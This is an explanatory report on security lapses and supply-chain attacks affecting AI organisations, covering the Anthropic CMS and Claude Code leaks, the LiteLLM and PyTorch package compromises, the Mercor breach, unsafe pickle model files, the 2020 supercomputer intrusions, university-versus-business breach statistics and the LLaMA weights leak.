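The developer identified the system as Sanity, a commercial product that by default lets anyone read published content without logging in. Some websites need this because visitors' browsers fetch text directly from Sanity. Anthropic's own server appears to assemble the pages before sending them, so Anthropic could have switched off public access without affecting the site.

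The developer suspects that someone at Anthropic pressed "publish" in Sanity before the website had a page to show the post. If so, the post was public in Sanity but not visible on the website, and staff who checked the website would have thought it was still private. Someone at Anthropic had created and last edited the post on 13 March, nearly two weeks before Fortune's report.

Fortune reported that after it contacted Anthropic, the company removed the public's ability to search the store and retrieve documents. The draft was gone when the developer looked for it, but Sanity keeps earlier versions, for a year by default on business accounts. The developer could still read the draft by requesting an older version, just as people can recover a deleted key from a repository's history. The developer emailed Anthropic at ten that evening and received a reply nine minutes later. By morning, Anthropic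 had blocked all access without a login.

Nolan notes that AI coding tools make such files easier to find. The developer had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to send test requests to Sanity, and Claude retrieved the content.

### The source code of Claude Code

Five days after Fortune's report, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of its coding assistant Claude Code on npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. Such packages usually contain a compact version of the program that is hard for people to read. This one also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compact version to the original code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the source map pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. If so, Anthropic made two mistakes by shipping the source map and leaving the archive open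 to anyone who had the address.

Chaofan Shou, whom VentureBeat describes as an intern at Solayer Labs, announced the discovery on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March, with a download link. Within hours, people had copied the code to several GitHub repositories. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that these quickly gathered tens of thousands of stars and forks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code comprised nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic's faulty version is no longer available, but the company cannot recall the copies.

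Anthropic said that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, adds that it did not include Claude's weights. It did include the harness, the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and limits its behaviour. A competitor could study the harness to improve its own product. According to Axios, outside developers had already worked out much of how Claude Code functioned, so the main news was the unreleased features, dozens of which appeared finished. One would let Claude Code keep working in the background while the user was idle.

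The unreleased features revealed by the Claude Code leak are an unreliable guide to Anthropic's plans. NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that 90% of the team's ideas never ship. The leak may have done more damage by exposing a defence against copying. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* describes a feature that can add fake tools to the instructions sent to the model, to spoil the data of anyone recording Claude Code's traffic to train a rival. A competitor who knows about the fake tools can try to filter them out.

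Npm's publishing tool generally includes everything in the package folder unless the developer lists files to leave out. The blog post *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* says an engineer forgot to add one line excluding source maps. Anthropic has not confirmed that detail. Cherny denied that the cause was Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, and said the team had done a manual release step incorrectly. An automated check that stopped the release if the package contained a source map would have caught the mistake.

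Paz told Nolan that somebody seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them, which implies that the normal safeguards could let the company's source code through. Anthropic had received a warning in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way. The company removed that version.

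### Human error or the publishing process

Anthropic's spokespeople blamed human error for both of its leaks in March 2026. Cherny disagreed about the source code leak. "It's never an individual's fault," he wrote in a post quoted in ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. He blamed "the process, the culture, or the infra[structure]" and said the team had already automated more of the release. In a story carried by NDTV, Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, blamed "process errors" and linked them to the product's very fast release cycle.

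Someone at Microsoft chose an expiry date in 2051, and someone at Anthropic missed a step. Both were mistakes, but small risks add up over many releases, just as they do over many people handling keys, so a team that releases often should expect to make a mistake eventually. The second leak at Anthropic is stronger evidence that human error isn't the full explanation, because thirteen months after the first, the company still had no check that could stop the same kind of leak.

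The defaults also hid the mistakes. Anthropic's website system made files public by default, so a forgotten setting changed nothing that staff would notice. If the system had kept every file private until someone released it, a forgotten setting would have left a blank space on a page, and somebody would have fixed it that day. Npm also lets developers list the files to include instead of the files to leave out. If they forget a file that the program needs, the program breaks, but the mistake doesn't expose the source code.

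Safer defaults would not have prevented every mistake. Microsoft's automatic check detected the problem, but the finding was dismissed. The original link also had an expiry date as a safeguard, but when it expired in October 2021, somebody chose a new date thirty years away. Azure could have refused that date, but the researchers would still have needed an easy way to keep their downloads working.

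## Malicious code in packages and model files that AI teams install

Anyone who downloaded Microsoft's image-recognition models in 2022 was trusting files that a stranger could have replaced. AI researchers take this kind of risk every day, because they build on code by people they have never met. They download it in packages, or bundles of ready-made code, mostly from the Python Package Index (PyPI). PyPI is the main public registry for Python, the usual programming language for machine learning. The installer also automatically fetches any other packages that a package needs, called its dependencies, and whatever those need in turn. A researcher who asks for three packages can end up with dozens, and hardly anybody reads them all.

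A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target trusts. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance who the victims will be. Installers usually pick the newest version of a package they can find, unless the project pins the package by naming an exact version. A malicious release can therefore reach thousands of machines within minutes.

### The PyTorch nightly build, December 2022

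PyTorch is free software for building and training models, and its developers publish a new test version every night. In December 2022, the nightly version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and pip, Python's standard installer, installed that one instead. According to PyTorch's notice, this affected people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the stable version. The malicious package copied affected users' login keys, settings and up to a thousand files from their home folders.

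A person claiming responsibility said the incident was security research and promised to delete the data, but outsiders could not verify this. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI so nobody else could claim the new name.

PyPI has since made publishing harder to abuse. Its *Incident Report* (2026) notes that everyone who publishes there has needed two-factor login since the start of 2024, and that users can now report malware with a button. But while the PyTorch attacker used a name that nobody had registered on PyPI, attackers by 2026 were stealing the publishing rights to packages already in use. Renaming a dependency does not prevent that kind of attack.

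### How attackers gained control of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, by PyPI's estimate. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it after compromising a security tool.

A hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws, and LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy automatically. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses in their build system. They had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the system fetched the compromised one. Every step of the build shared one environment. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored in that environment as fixed values, where Trivy could read them.

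LWN, a news site that covers free software, gives a similar account, in which the malware collected one LiteLLM developer's PyPI credentials. The attackers used them to upload malicious code directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. That code never appeared in LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it.

The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. In 1.82.7, the malware ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the part that companies use to route requests to models. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, including during installation, so it could steal a person's credentials even if they never used LiteLLM.

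FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware stole data including keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and records of typed commands. The malware encrypted the data and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. If it found the right credential for a cluster (a group of machines that work together), it also copied the secrets stored there and tried to install a back door on every machine in the cluster. In a research group with a shared cluster, one person's installation could expose everyone's work.

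FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, found the malware by luck. A plugin in an engineer's code editor had pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency, and a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the malware would otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer (InfoQ, 2026).

The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. Proulx (2026), writing for the vendor Boost Security, found that they used a hijacked GitHub account to close the public report of the problem. They also made 70 of the company's private repositories public.

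### How long the malware was available and how many people downloaded it

Sources disagree on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46 minutes, PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, and *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), from the security vendor Snyk, says about three hours. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI blocked the versions. It received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the malware would already have been gone if LiteLLM's or FutureSearch's figure were right.

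The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. The rates, about 1,020 and 780 a minute, are reasonably consistent. The often-quoted figure of 47,000 excludes downloads from more than two-thirds of the attack's duration.

Neither figure counts victims. Automated build systems often reinstall their packages on every run, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. Nearly a third of the downloads that FutureSearch counted were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only if someone loaded the proxy. But a single download on a build server can expose a whole company's credentials.

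Pinning made a large difference. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that listed LiteLLM as a dependency would have accepted a malicious version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, pinned its dependencies, so its users were safe.

### The breach at Mercor

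About a week after the attack, the start-up Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks computer attacks, called Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge being hit by the campaign. In The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the company describes itself as one of thousands of affected firms, but it did not name any others and had a reason to stress that it was not alone.

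The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. It published samples that appeared to include internal chat messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor did not answer questions about these claims and that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. The data may have come from TeamPCP, which Wiz researchers believed had begun working with Lapsus$.

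A Meta spokesperson confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, and said its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also investigating.

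None of these companies has confirmed that it lost training secrets. Such a loss would be serious, because the tasks a developer orders from Mercor can reveal what it is trying to teach its models. A rival could learn from them without accessing the developer's own systems, and because Mercor works for several competitors, one theft could expose all their plans.

By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes what it calls "speculative claims".

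The number of other victims is uncertain. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a stolen archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain in the archive suggests that the thieves had some of its data, but not that anyone then entered its systems. Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign, which included many attacks besides the one on LiteLLM, affected more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials. They charged two men in August, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), but the charges remain unproven.

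AI developers can also pass malware on to their customers. In May, attackers published a malicious version of the package that the French developer Mistral provides for using its models, according to another LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's service without using that package.

### Model files that can run code

Opening a model file can run malicious code, even though the file should contain only numbers and may seem safer than a package. For years, researchers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can make Python run other code. That code can access whatever the person who opened the file can reach from their machine. Python's documentation warns people to open only pickle files that they trust.

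In 2022, Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no instructions to run. PyTorch can still open pickle files, but since version 2.6, released in January 2025, by default it rejects instructions outside a short approved list. Researchers can switch this protection off, and some do because an older model will not load otherwise.

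*PickleBall* (Kellas and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the old pickle format, though that share may have fallen since. It also found that restricted loading failed for about 15% of those models. A researcher who needs a model that won't load this way has to trust its publisher, convert the file on an isolated machine or do without it.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for dangerous instructions, but scanners miss some. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that the site had not flagged. The safetensors format can't protect a researcher who agrees to run the separate Python code that comes with some models.

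### What the defences cost researchers

PyPI recommends many of the same defences as Dholakia and Jaff, but neither source estimates how much time those defences take. The time requirements below are based on how each defence works.

| Defence | How it works | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | A lock file lists the exact version of every package, with a checksum that reveals any change to the file. | Someone must update the list and test whether the new versions work together. |
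| Delayed updates | The installer ignores releases newer than a set age, such as three days. | New features arrive late, and urgent security fixes need an exception. |
| Isolated build machines | Testing, security scans and publishing run separately, each with only the credentials it needs. | Setting this up takes engineering time, and small groups may have nobody to do it. |
| Short-lived credentials | The build system receives a new credential for each release, which soon expires. | The initial set-up takes time, but afterwards nobody has to replace old keys by hand. |

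Researchers who publish code can easily miss that pinning versions in a lock file protects only their own group's installations. People who install the group's package get whatever versions its published requirements allow, which can include a malicious release that the group itself avoided.

Waiting three days to install new releases would have stopped both malicious versions of LiteLLM, since PyPI blocked them within hours. But a delay works only if somebody finds the malware during the wait, and in March an engineer found it because their machine had installed it the day it was released. If everyone waited, there would be fewer accidental discoveries, and users would depend more on people who scan new releases. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign hit telnyx, a package for telephone services. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block, but the malicious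 release was still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

Researchers will probably find the delay the most annoying of these defences. They may need the latest version of a package to use a newly released model, and three days can seem long when rivals are already testing the model. PyPI explains how to skip the delay for a single installation. Skipping it is useful for an urgent security fix, but a group that does so for every interesting new model loses most of the protection.

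### The second LiteLLM attack, October 2026

LiteLLM adopted many of these defences after March. The German trade publication IT-Administrator reports in *LiteLLM* that the project began using short-lived credentials for publishing and signing its container images, and that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release. Attackers nevertheless published another malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

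The attack began with a leaked key, according to the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). On 27 May, somebody committed a file to a public repository, exposing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the company's account. The tool only needed permission to propose code changes, but the token gave control of every repository. The attacker then stole two more engineers' tokens and changed the release system to take code from a lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The system signed the result as usual, so a valid signature did not show that the code was safe.

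Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to get bug fixes out faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used two stolen tokens to do both. Wang points out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. But the original rule might have forced the attacker to make a more conspicuous change.

The malicious package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. This time the official container images also contained the malware. They stayed available until 14:20 UTC, 57 minutes longer than the package, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials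 could reach. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

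## Universities and shared research computers compared with companies

The intruder who attacked LiteLLM in October 2026 started with one leaked key and used it to find others. Six years earlier, intruders had moved between university supercomputers in much the same way. Universities have students, visitors and shared machines, which could make their AI groups less secure than companies. Some evidence supports this, but most of it concerns whole universities rather than AI groups.

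### The supercomputer intrusions of May 2020

Researchers from many institutions share a supercomputer and connect to it over the internet. They usually log in with SSH, a standard method for controlling a remote machine. Instead of typing a password, a user can keep a private SSH key in a file. Anyone who has that file can log in, unless the user has locked it with a passphrase.

On 11 May 2020, the University of Edinburgh took its Archer supercomputer offline after what it called "a security exploitation on the Archer login nodes", the machines through which users connect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Miners Take Out Supercomputers Working on #COVID19* reported that the attacks interrupted research on the pandemic. Dresden's technical university shut down its Taurus supercomputer, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*, and the Swiss national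 supercomputing centre, CSCS, cut off outside access. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, counted nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom in its summary *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020).

The security team of EGI, a federation that coordinates research computing across Europe, analysed two of the incidents. It found that an attacker was "hopping from one victim to another" with stolen SSH credentials and using the machines to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. EGI could not confirm how the attacker had obtained the credentials. WeLiveSecurity (2020), a security vendor's news site, reported that there were also victims in China and North America.

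Intruders can hop between computing centres because researchers use several machines. Suppose a physicist often copies data between two centres and, to save time, leaves the private key for the second in her folder at the first. An intruder who takes control of the first centre can read that folder and log in to the second as her, because the key is valid. If other users have left keys at the second centre, the intruder can go on to a third. Each centre may have patched its software and checked its settings, and still admit the intruder because of what a user did at another centre.

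Sources disagree about whose credentials the attackers used. INCIBE says they belonged to members of the institutions that housed the machines. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* reports that Cado Security, a British company, traced them to members of universities elsewhere, which TechRadar places in Canada, China and Poland. Cado's account is probably more reliable because the company examined the malware samples. If Cado is right, the security of European centres depended on how well researchers on other continents protected their credentials.

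EGI said its two incidents might be unrelated, and there was no official finding that one group was behind all the attacks. The operators also did not publish details, so the motive for the Archer attack is less certain than the headlines suggest. EGI (2020) said it had no evidence of any effect on its federation's data centres.

Edinburgh worked with the NCSC and replaced every password and SSH key on Archer. Archer's operators also told users that when the service returned they would need both a key with a passphrase and a password, so a stolen key file alone would no longer be enough to log in. RWTH Aachen's own supercomputer was apparently unaffected, but its *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* advised people with accounts at the affected centres to change any credentials they had stored there, including keys to code repositories, and the credentials for any other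 system they had logged in to from there. Otherwise, the intruder could still have used those credentials to get into other centres after one had replaced its keys.

The University of Bath's response shows how few people may run such a machine. Davenport, one of the incident's commanders, describes it in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. His list of the people involved includes one system administrator and one research software engineer, both reporting to a manager who was on paternity leave. Bath learned of the problem because this manager still read his email and forwarded a message about Archer. He had received it through a national mailing list that he belonged to because of a different supercomputer. Davenport was the lead academic for high-performance computing, a role that did not appear on any organisation chart.

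### Breach rates for British universities and businesses

The 2020 attacks show how shared research computers can fail, but give no evidence of how often companies fail. A British government survey allows a better comparison because it asks universities and businesses many of the same questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers 2,112 businesses, and its education annex covers 49 higher-education institutions. In interviews between August and December 2025, 98% of the higher-education institutions reported identifying a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 43% of the businesses.

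This comparison makes universities look worse than they are. Most British businesses are very small, and a large organisation has more accounts to attack. The figure was 69% among large businesses and 63% in the information and communication sector, which includes software companies. The survey also counts failed attacks, even a single deceptive email, and about half of the businesses that reported any incident reported only phishing.

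Universities also report more breaches partly because they are better at detecting them. According to DSIT, 96% of the universities surveyed used security monitoring tools, compared with 32% of businesses. DSIT warns that the survey leaves out breaches that organisations didn't notice. Businesses probably missed more of these than universities did.

The sample of universities is also small. The 98% means that 48 of the 49 had identified a breach or attack. Infosecurity Magazine presented this as worse than the previous year's 91%, but that survey included only 32 universities, of which 29 must have reported one. DSIT treats the two results as similar. Its margin of error for universities is up to 11.9 percentage points, and is largest for answers near 50%.

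Damage is harder to overlook than an attempted attack, so it should be a fairer measure. DSIT reports it only for universities and further education colleges together. Among organisations that had identified a breach or attack, 49% of universities and colleges reported harm to their systems, such as lost files or accounts that attackers had used, compared with 19% of businesses. Counting organisations that identified nothing, the figures are about 46% of universities and colleges and 8% of businesses. Size still explains part of the difference, and DSIT does not give the equivalent figure for large businesses. But the gap is wide, and universities and colleges were also more likely to report malware (51% against 16%) and unauthorised access by staff (29% against 2%).

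Even so, universities did better than businesses on most of the precautions that the survey asked about.

| Measure | Universities | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior person responsible for computer security | 100% | 31% | 68% |
| A formal plan for responding to incidents | 92% | 25% | 76% |
| A review of the risks from immediate suppliers | 80% | 15% | 48% |
| Action on all of the government's "10 Steps to Cyber Security" | 45% | 3% | 30% |
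| Access only from devices the organisation owns | 20% | 66% | Not given |
| Personal data held without encryption or anonymisation | 49% | 14% | Not given |

The last two rows matter most for research groups. A university can have a plan, a responsible director and good monitoring, and still let people connect from laptops it does not control. METR, a small research organisation with no students, lost its key this way, through a personal machine.

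One university told DSIT's interviewers that its security team had shrunk from five people to one, leaving nobody to install updates promptly. Another closed about 150,000 inactive alumni accounts after attackers used some of them. The share of universities testing their staff's security awareness, for example with mock phishing emails, fell from 94% to 71% in a year, although the small samples make that change uncertain.

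Attackers seem to get into universities in much the same ways as into other organisations. Sophos (2026), which sells protection against ransomware, found that deceptive messages, stolen credentials and password guessing started 85% of ransomware attacks on education, compared with 79% across all the sectors it surveyed. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figures cover only organisations that suffered such an attack, so they do not show which sector attackers enter more often.

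None of these figures isolates AI groups. DSIT interviewed IT and security specialists, who may not know about a server under a professor's desk or a cloud machine that a student rents with a grant. If AI groups run more of their own equipment than other departments do, the university's central controls will protect them less. Frontier developers are also a tiny and unusual part of the information and communication sector.

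### How people who build models treat security

Studies of machine-learning practitioners are more relevant, though nearly all of them concern companies. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a model developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, on behalf of Microsoft. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees and ten worked in cybersecurity. None was a start-up, and only two built their machine-learning systems from scratch.

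Twenty-two of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems. (The paper elsewhere gives the figure as 25 of 28, but its table supports the lower count.) One security analyst said that attacks on models looked futuristic and that the main threat was deceptive emails and ordinary malware. That view was sensible at the time, and *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the 2022 survey of practitioners, also concluded that attacks on models were less common in practice than other security incidents.

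Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose corrupted training data and six chose model theft. Nobody chose attacks on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies, such as the LiteLLM attacks, although both types were on the list. Each organisation could name only one attack, so some may have ranked these second. Many of the security analysts assumed that packages such as PyTorch were safe from manipulation because large companies had released them.

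Three years later, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing website Upwork, to study why companies leave models undefended. Almost none had tested their models against attacks before release, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards. Machine-learning and security teams hardly spoke to each other, and it was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model. Several interviewees thought of machine learning and security as separate fields.

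The interviewees worked on problems such as sales forecasts and property prices, so they do not represent the staff of a frontier developer. Mink and colleagues looked for obstacles and deliberately did not estimate how common each was. Unclear responsibility is still a plausible problem for any group whose researchers run their own systems, including a university laboratory.

Newer studies have found similar attitudes in other groups. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China, only one of whom had a background in security or privacy. When asked about security, the developers tended to talk about harmful or false answers, which their users would complain about, and to overlook attacks on the system. They relied on improvised safeguards and expected their model suppliers to deal with the rest.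 Some of the 15 industry participants interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) felt that security was not keeping up with the technology.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* surveyed 12 professionals and separately tried out a hacking exercise on students, so despite its title it does not compare the security of companies with that of universities. Professionals who had studied or worked in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models. The survey found no such link for a background in machine learning. With only 12 people, this is weak evidence. The test for work experience in security gave a p-value of 0.035 and the one for machine learning gave 0.056, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, and one different answer could have changed either result.

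No study seems to have compared the security of university AI groups with that of AI companies, or of AI groups in general with ordinary companies. Such a study would have to test both sides in the same way, for example by searching for leaked keys with the same tools or sending the same mock phishing emails. Until then, the comparison has to rest on how the two kinds of organisation work.

### Why the risks differ

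People come and go often in a university group. A doctoral student may stay for four years, a master's student for six months and a visitor for a summer. Each needs accounts, and the supervisor often has no administrator to close them when that person leaves. Groups sometimes share one login to a cloud service or a server because it is quicker than setting up several. Nobody can then tell who did what, and a former member can still get in until someone changes the password.

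Companies have temporary staff as well, and ByteDance has accused an intern of sabotaging its model training. But a company can issue a laptop on the first day, take it back on the last and make security rules part of the job. A university has less power over its researchers. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) notes that academics have "a high degree of cultural autonomy", meaning they are used to choosing their own tools and methods.

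The paper warns of a "workaround breach", in which a well-meaning researcher finds the secure system too slow and copies the data to a personal device. Stricter rules can make this more likely by making the workaround more attractive. The paper recommends matching the controls to the sensitivity of the data, explaining them to users, and making the secure system pleasant enough that people choose it. It also suggests small obstacles to copying, which a determined person could get round but which would make someone in a hurry stop and think. This advice would suit a company just as well, since the METR researcher and the xAI employee who leaked keys were not malicious either.

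Academics also publish more of their code. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. All-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, while the paper's statistical model predicts about 49% for all-industry teams. Coakley and colleagues found no such gap in documentation, perhaps because their industry papers included mixed teams, which may follow academic habits. University groups usually have no security department to check code before each release.

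Openness can help security too. *A Secure Future for Open-Source Computational Science and Engineering* (2022) notes that people who can reproduce a result can also detect tampering, by comparing a hash (a short code calculated from a file) of their output with the hash of the original. It argues for presenting security to researchers as part of the reproducibility they already value. It also recommends ordinary tools such as vulnerability scanners, but notes that there has been too little research on how well they suit research software, which scientists often write without training as programmers.

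Companies have more money for security, and the largest employ specialists whom few universities could afford. But they also attract better attackers, because they have more valuable things to steal. A thief who breaks into a university cluster may find computing time, unpublished papers and a student's API key, while one who breaks into a frontier developer may find the weights of a leading model. A company can therefore have much better defences than a university and still be more likely to suffer a serious theft. Companies also lose some of their advantage by rushing, as when LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to get bug fixes out sooner.

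A typical university group is probably easier to break into than a frontier developer, mainly because it has less control over people's devices and accounts. It is much less clear that it is easier to break into than a small AI start-up, which may have neither security staff nor a central IT department. Wiz found many prominent AI companies leaking keys, so it would be a mistake to assume that companies are generally more secure than universities.

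### How LLaMA's weights reached the public

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to selected researchers. Government officials and members of civil society organisations could also apply, and CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. Meta sent approved applicants a copy of the weights, while other large developers kept the weights of their best models on their own machines and let outsiders use those models only through a website or a programming interface.

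On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a link to the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link was a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another instead of from a central server, so Meta had no single copy to remove. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page for the model. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

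The files leaked without anyone needing to break into Meta. The company had relied on checking recipients' identities before sending the files, and on their promise not to share them. Better vetting could have lowered the risk of a leak from each person, but a single copy was enough for a leak, and small risks add up across many recipients, as they do with leaked keys.

The release was meant for researchers, but the person who posted the link did so anonymously and may not have been an academic, so academic habits may not be to blame. A similar leak from Mistral in January 2024 involved no academics. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish report that Mistral had shared a model with a few other companies, and that an employee of one of them leaked it. In both cases the developer gave out full copies of its model and lost control of them.

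In June 2023, US senators including Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns that LLaMA could be used for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, more openly, letting almost anyone download it under a licence.

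Others thought the wide availability did more good than harm. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that earlier open models had so far brought far more benefit than damage. It also said that people with bad intentions would use the leaked weights while careful researchers kept to Meta's terms. For example, a Stanford group that had built a model called Alpaca on LLaMA held back its weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

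A developer could avoid such leaks by never sending out weights, but this would limit outside research. Volkov and colleagues argue that a programming interface is not enough for a thorough audit, because an auditor who can only send questions and read answers sees little of how the model works. They propose secure reading rooms, where researchers hand in their phones and work with the full model under guard, or locked-down laptops that can't connect to storage devices. They suggest putting such rooms in universities, where academics could also use computers powerful enough to run the models. They present this as an opinion, and leave open whether working this way would reduce an auditor's productivity by a fifth or by far more.

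### Open research and research security in US policy

American universities also work under a federal policy that favours openness. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the government should classify research that must be kept secret for national security, and should not restrict publication of other research unless a law provides for it.

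The argument for this policy dates from the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined how the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. It concluded that open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of the losses. The panel thought that restrictions would slow American researchers, who depended on one another's results, and that the country would be safer staying ahead than trying to keep its science secret. The same reasoning applies to much of machine learning, where companies and universities have both built on published work.

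Later rules respond to a different worry, that foreign governments exploit open universities by secretly paying researchers or directing what information they share. In January 2021 the first Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33. It requires researchers who apply for federal money to disclose their other funding and foreign appointments. It also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research support to run a research security programme. White House guidelines of July 2024 require these programmes to cover computer security, foreign travel, and training in research security and export controls.

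Supporters say that openness depends on honesty about who is paying for the work, and that a university cannot judge a conflict of interest it does not know about. Critics fear that the rules will discourage legitimate collaboration and cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied foreign influence on research in 2019 and concluded that improper influence had occurred but that nobody had established its scale. It recommended keeping the 1985 directive and treating undisclosed interests as a breach of research integrity.

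The two policies conflict more over who may take part in research than over computer security. The 1985 directive protects the publication of research results, which do not include a laboratory's passwords or a company's confidential model. A group can therefore publish its code and still require separate accounts, managed laptops and a check for access keys before each release. A group that wants access to a company's unreleased model faces a harder problem. If the group accepts limits on what it may publish, its work may no longer count as fundamental research under US export rules, and the university may need a licence before some of its foreign students can take part.

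## Wide internal access at OpenAI and the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

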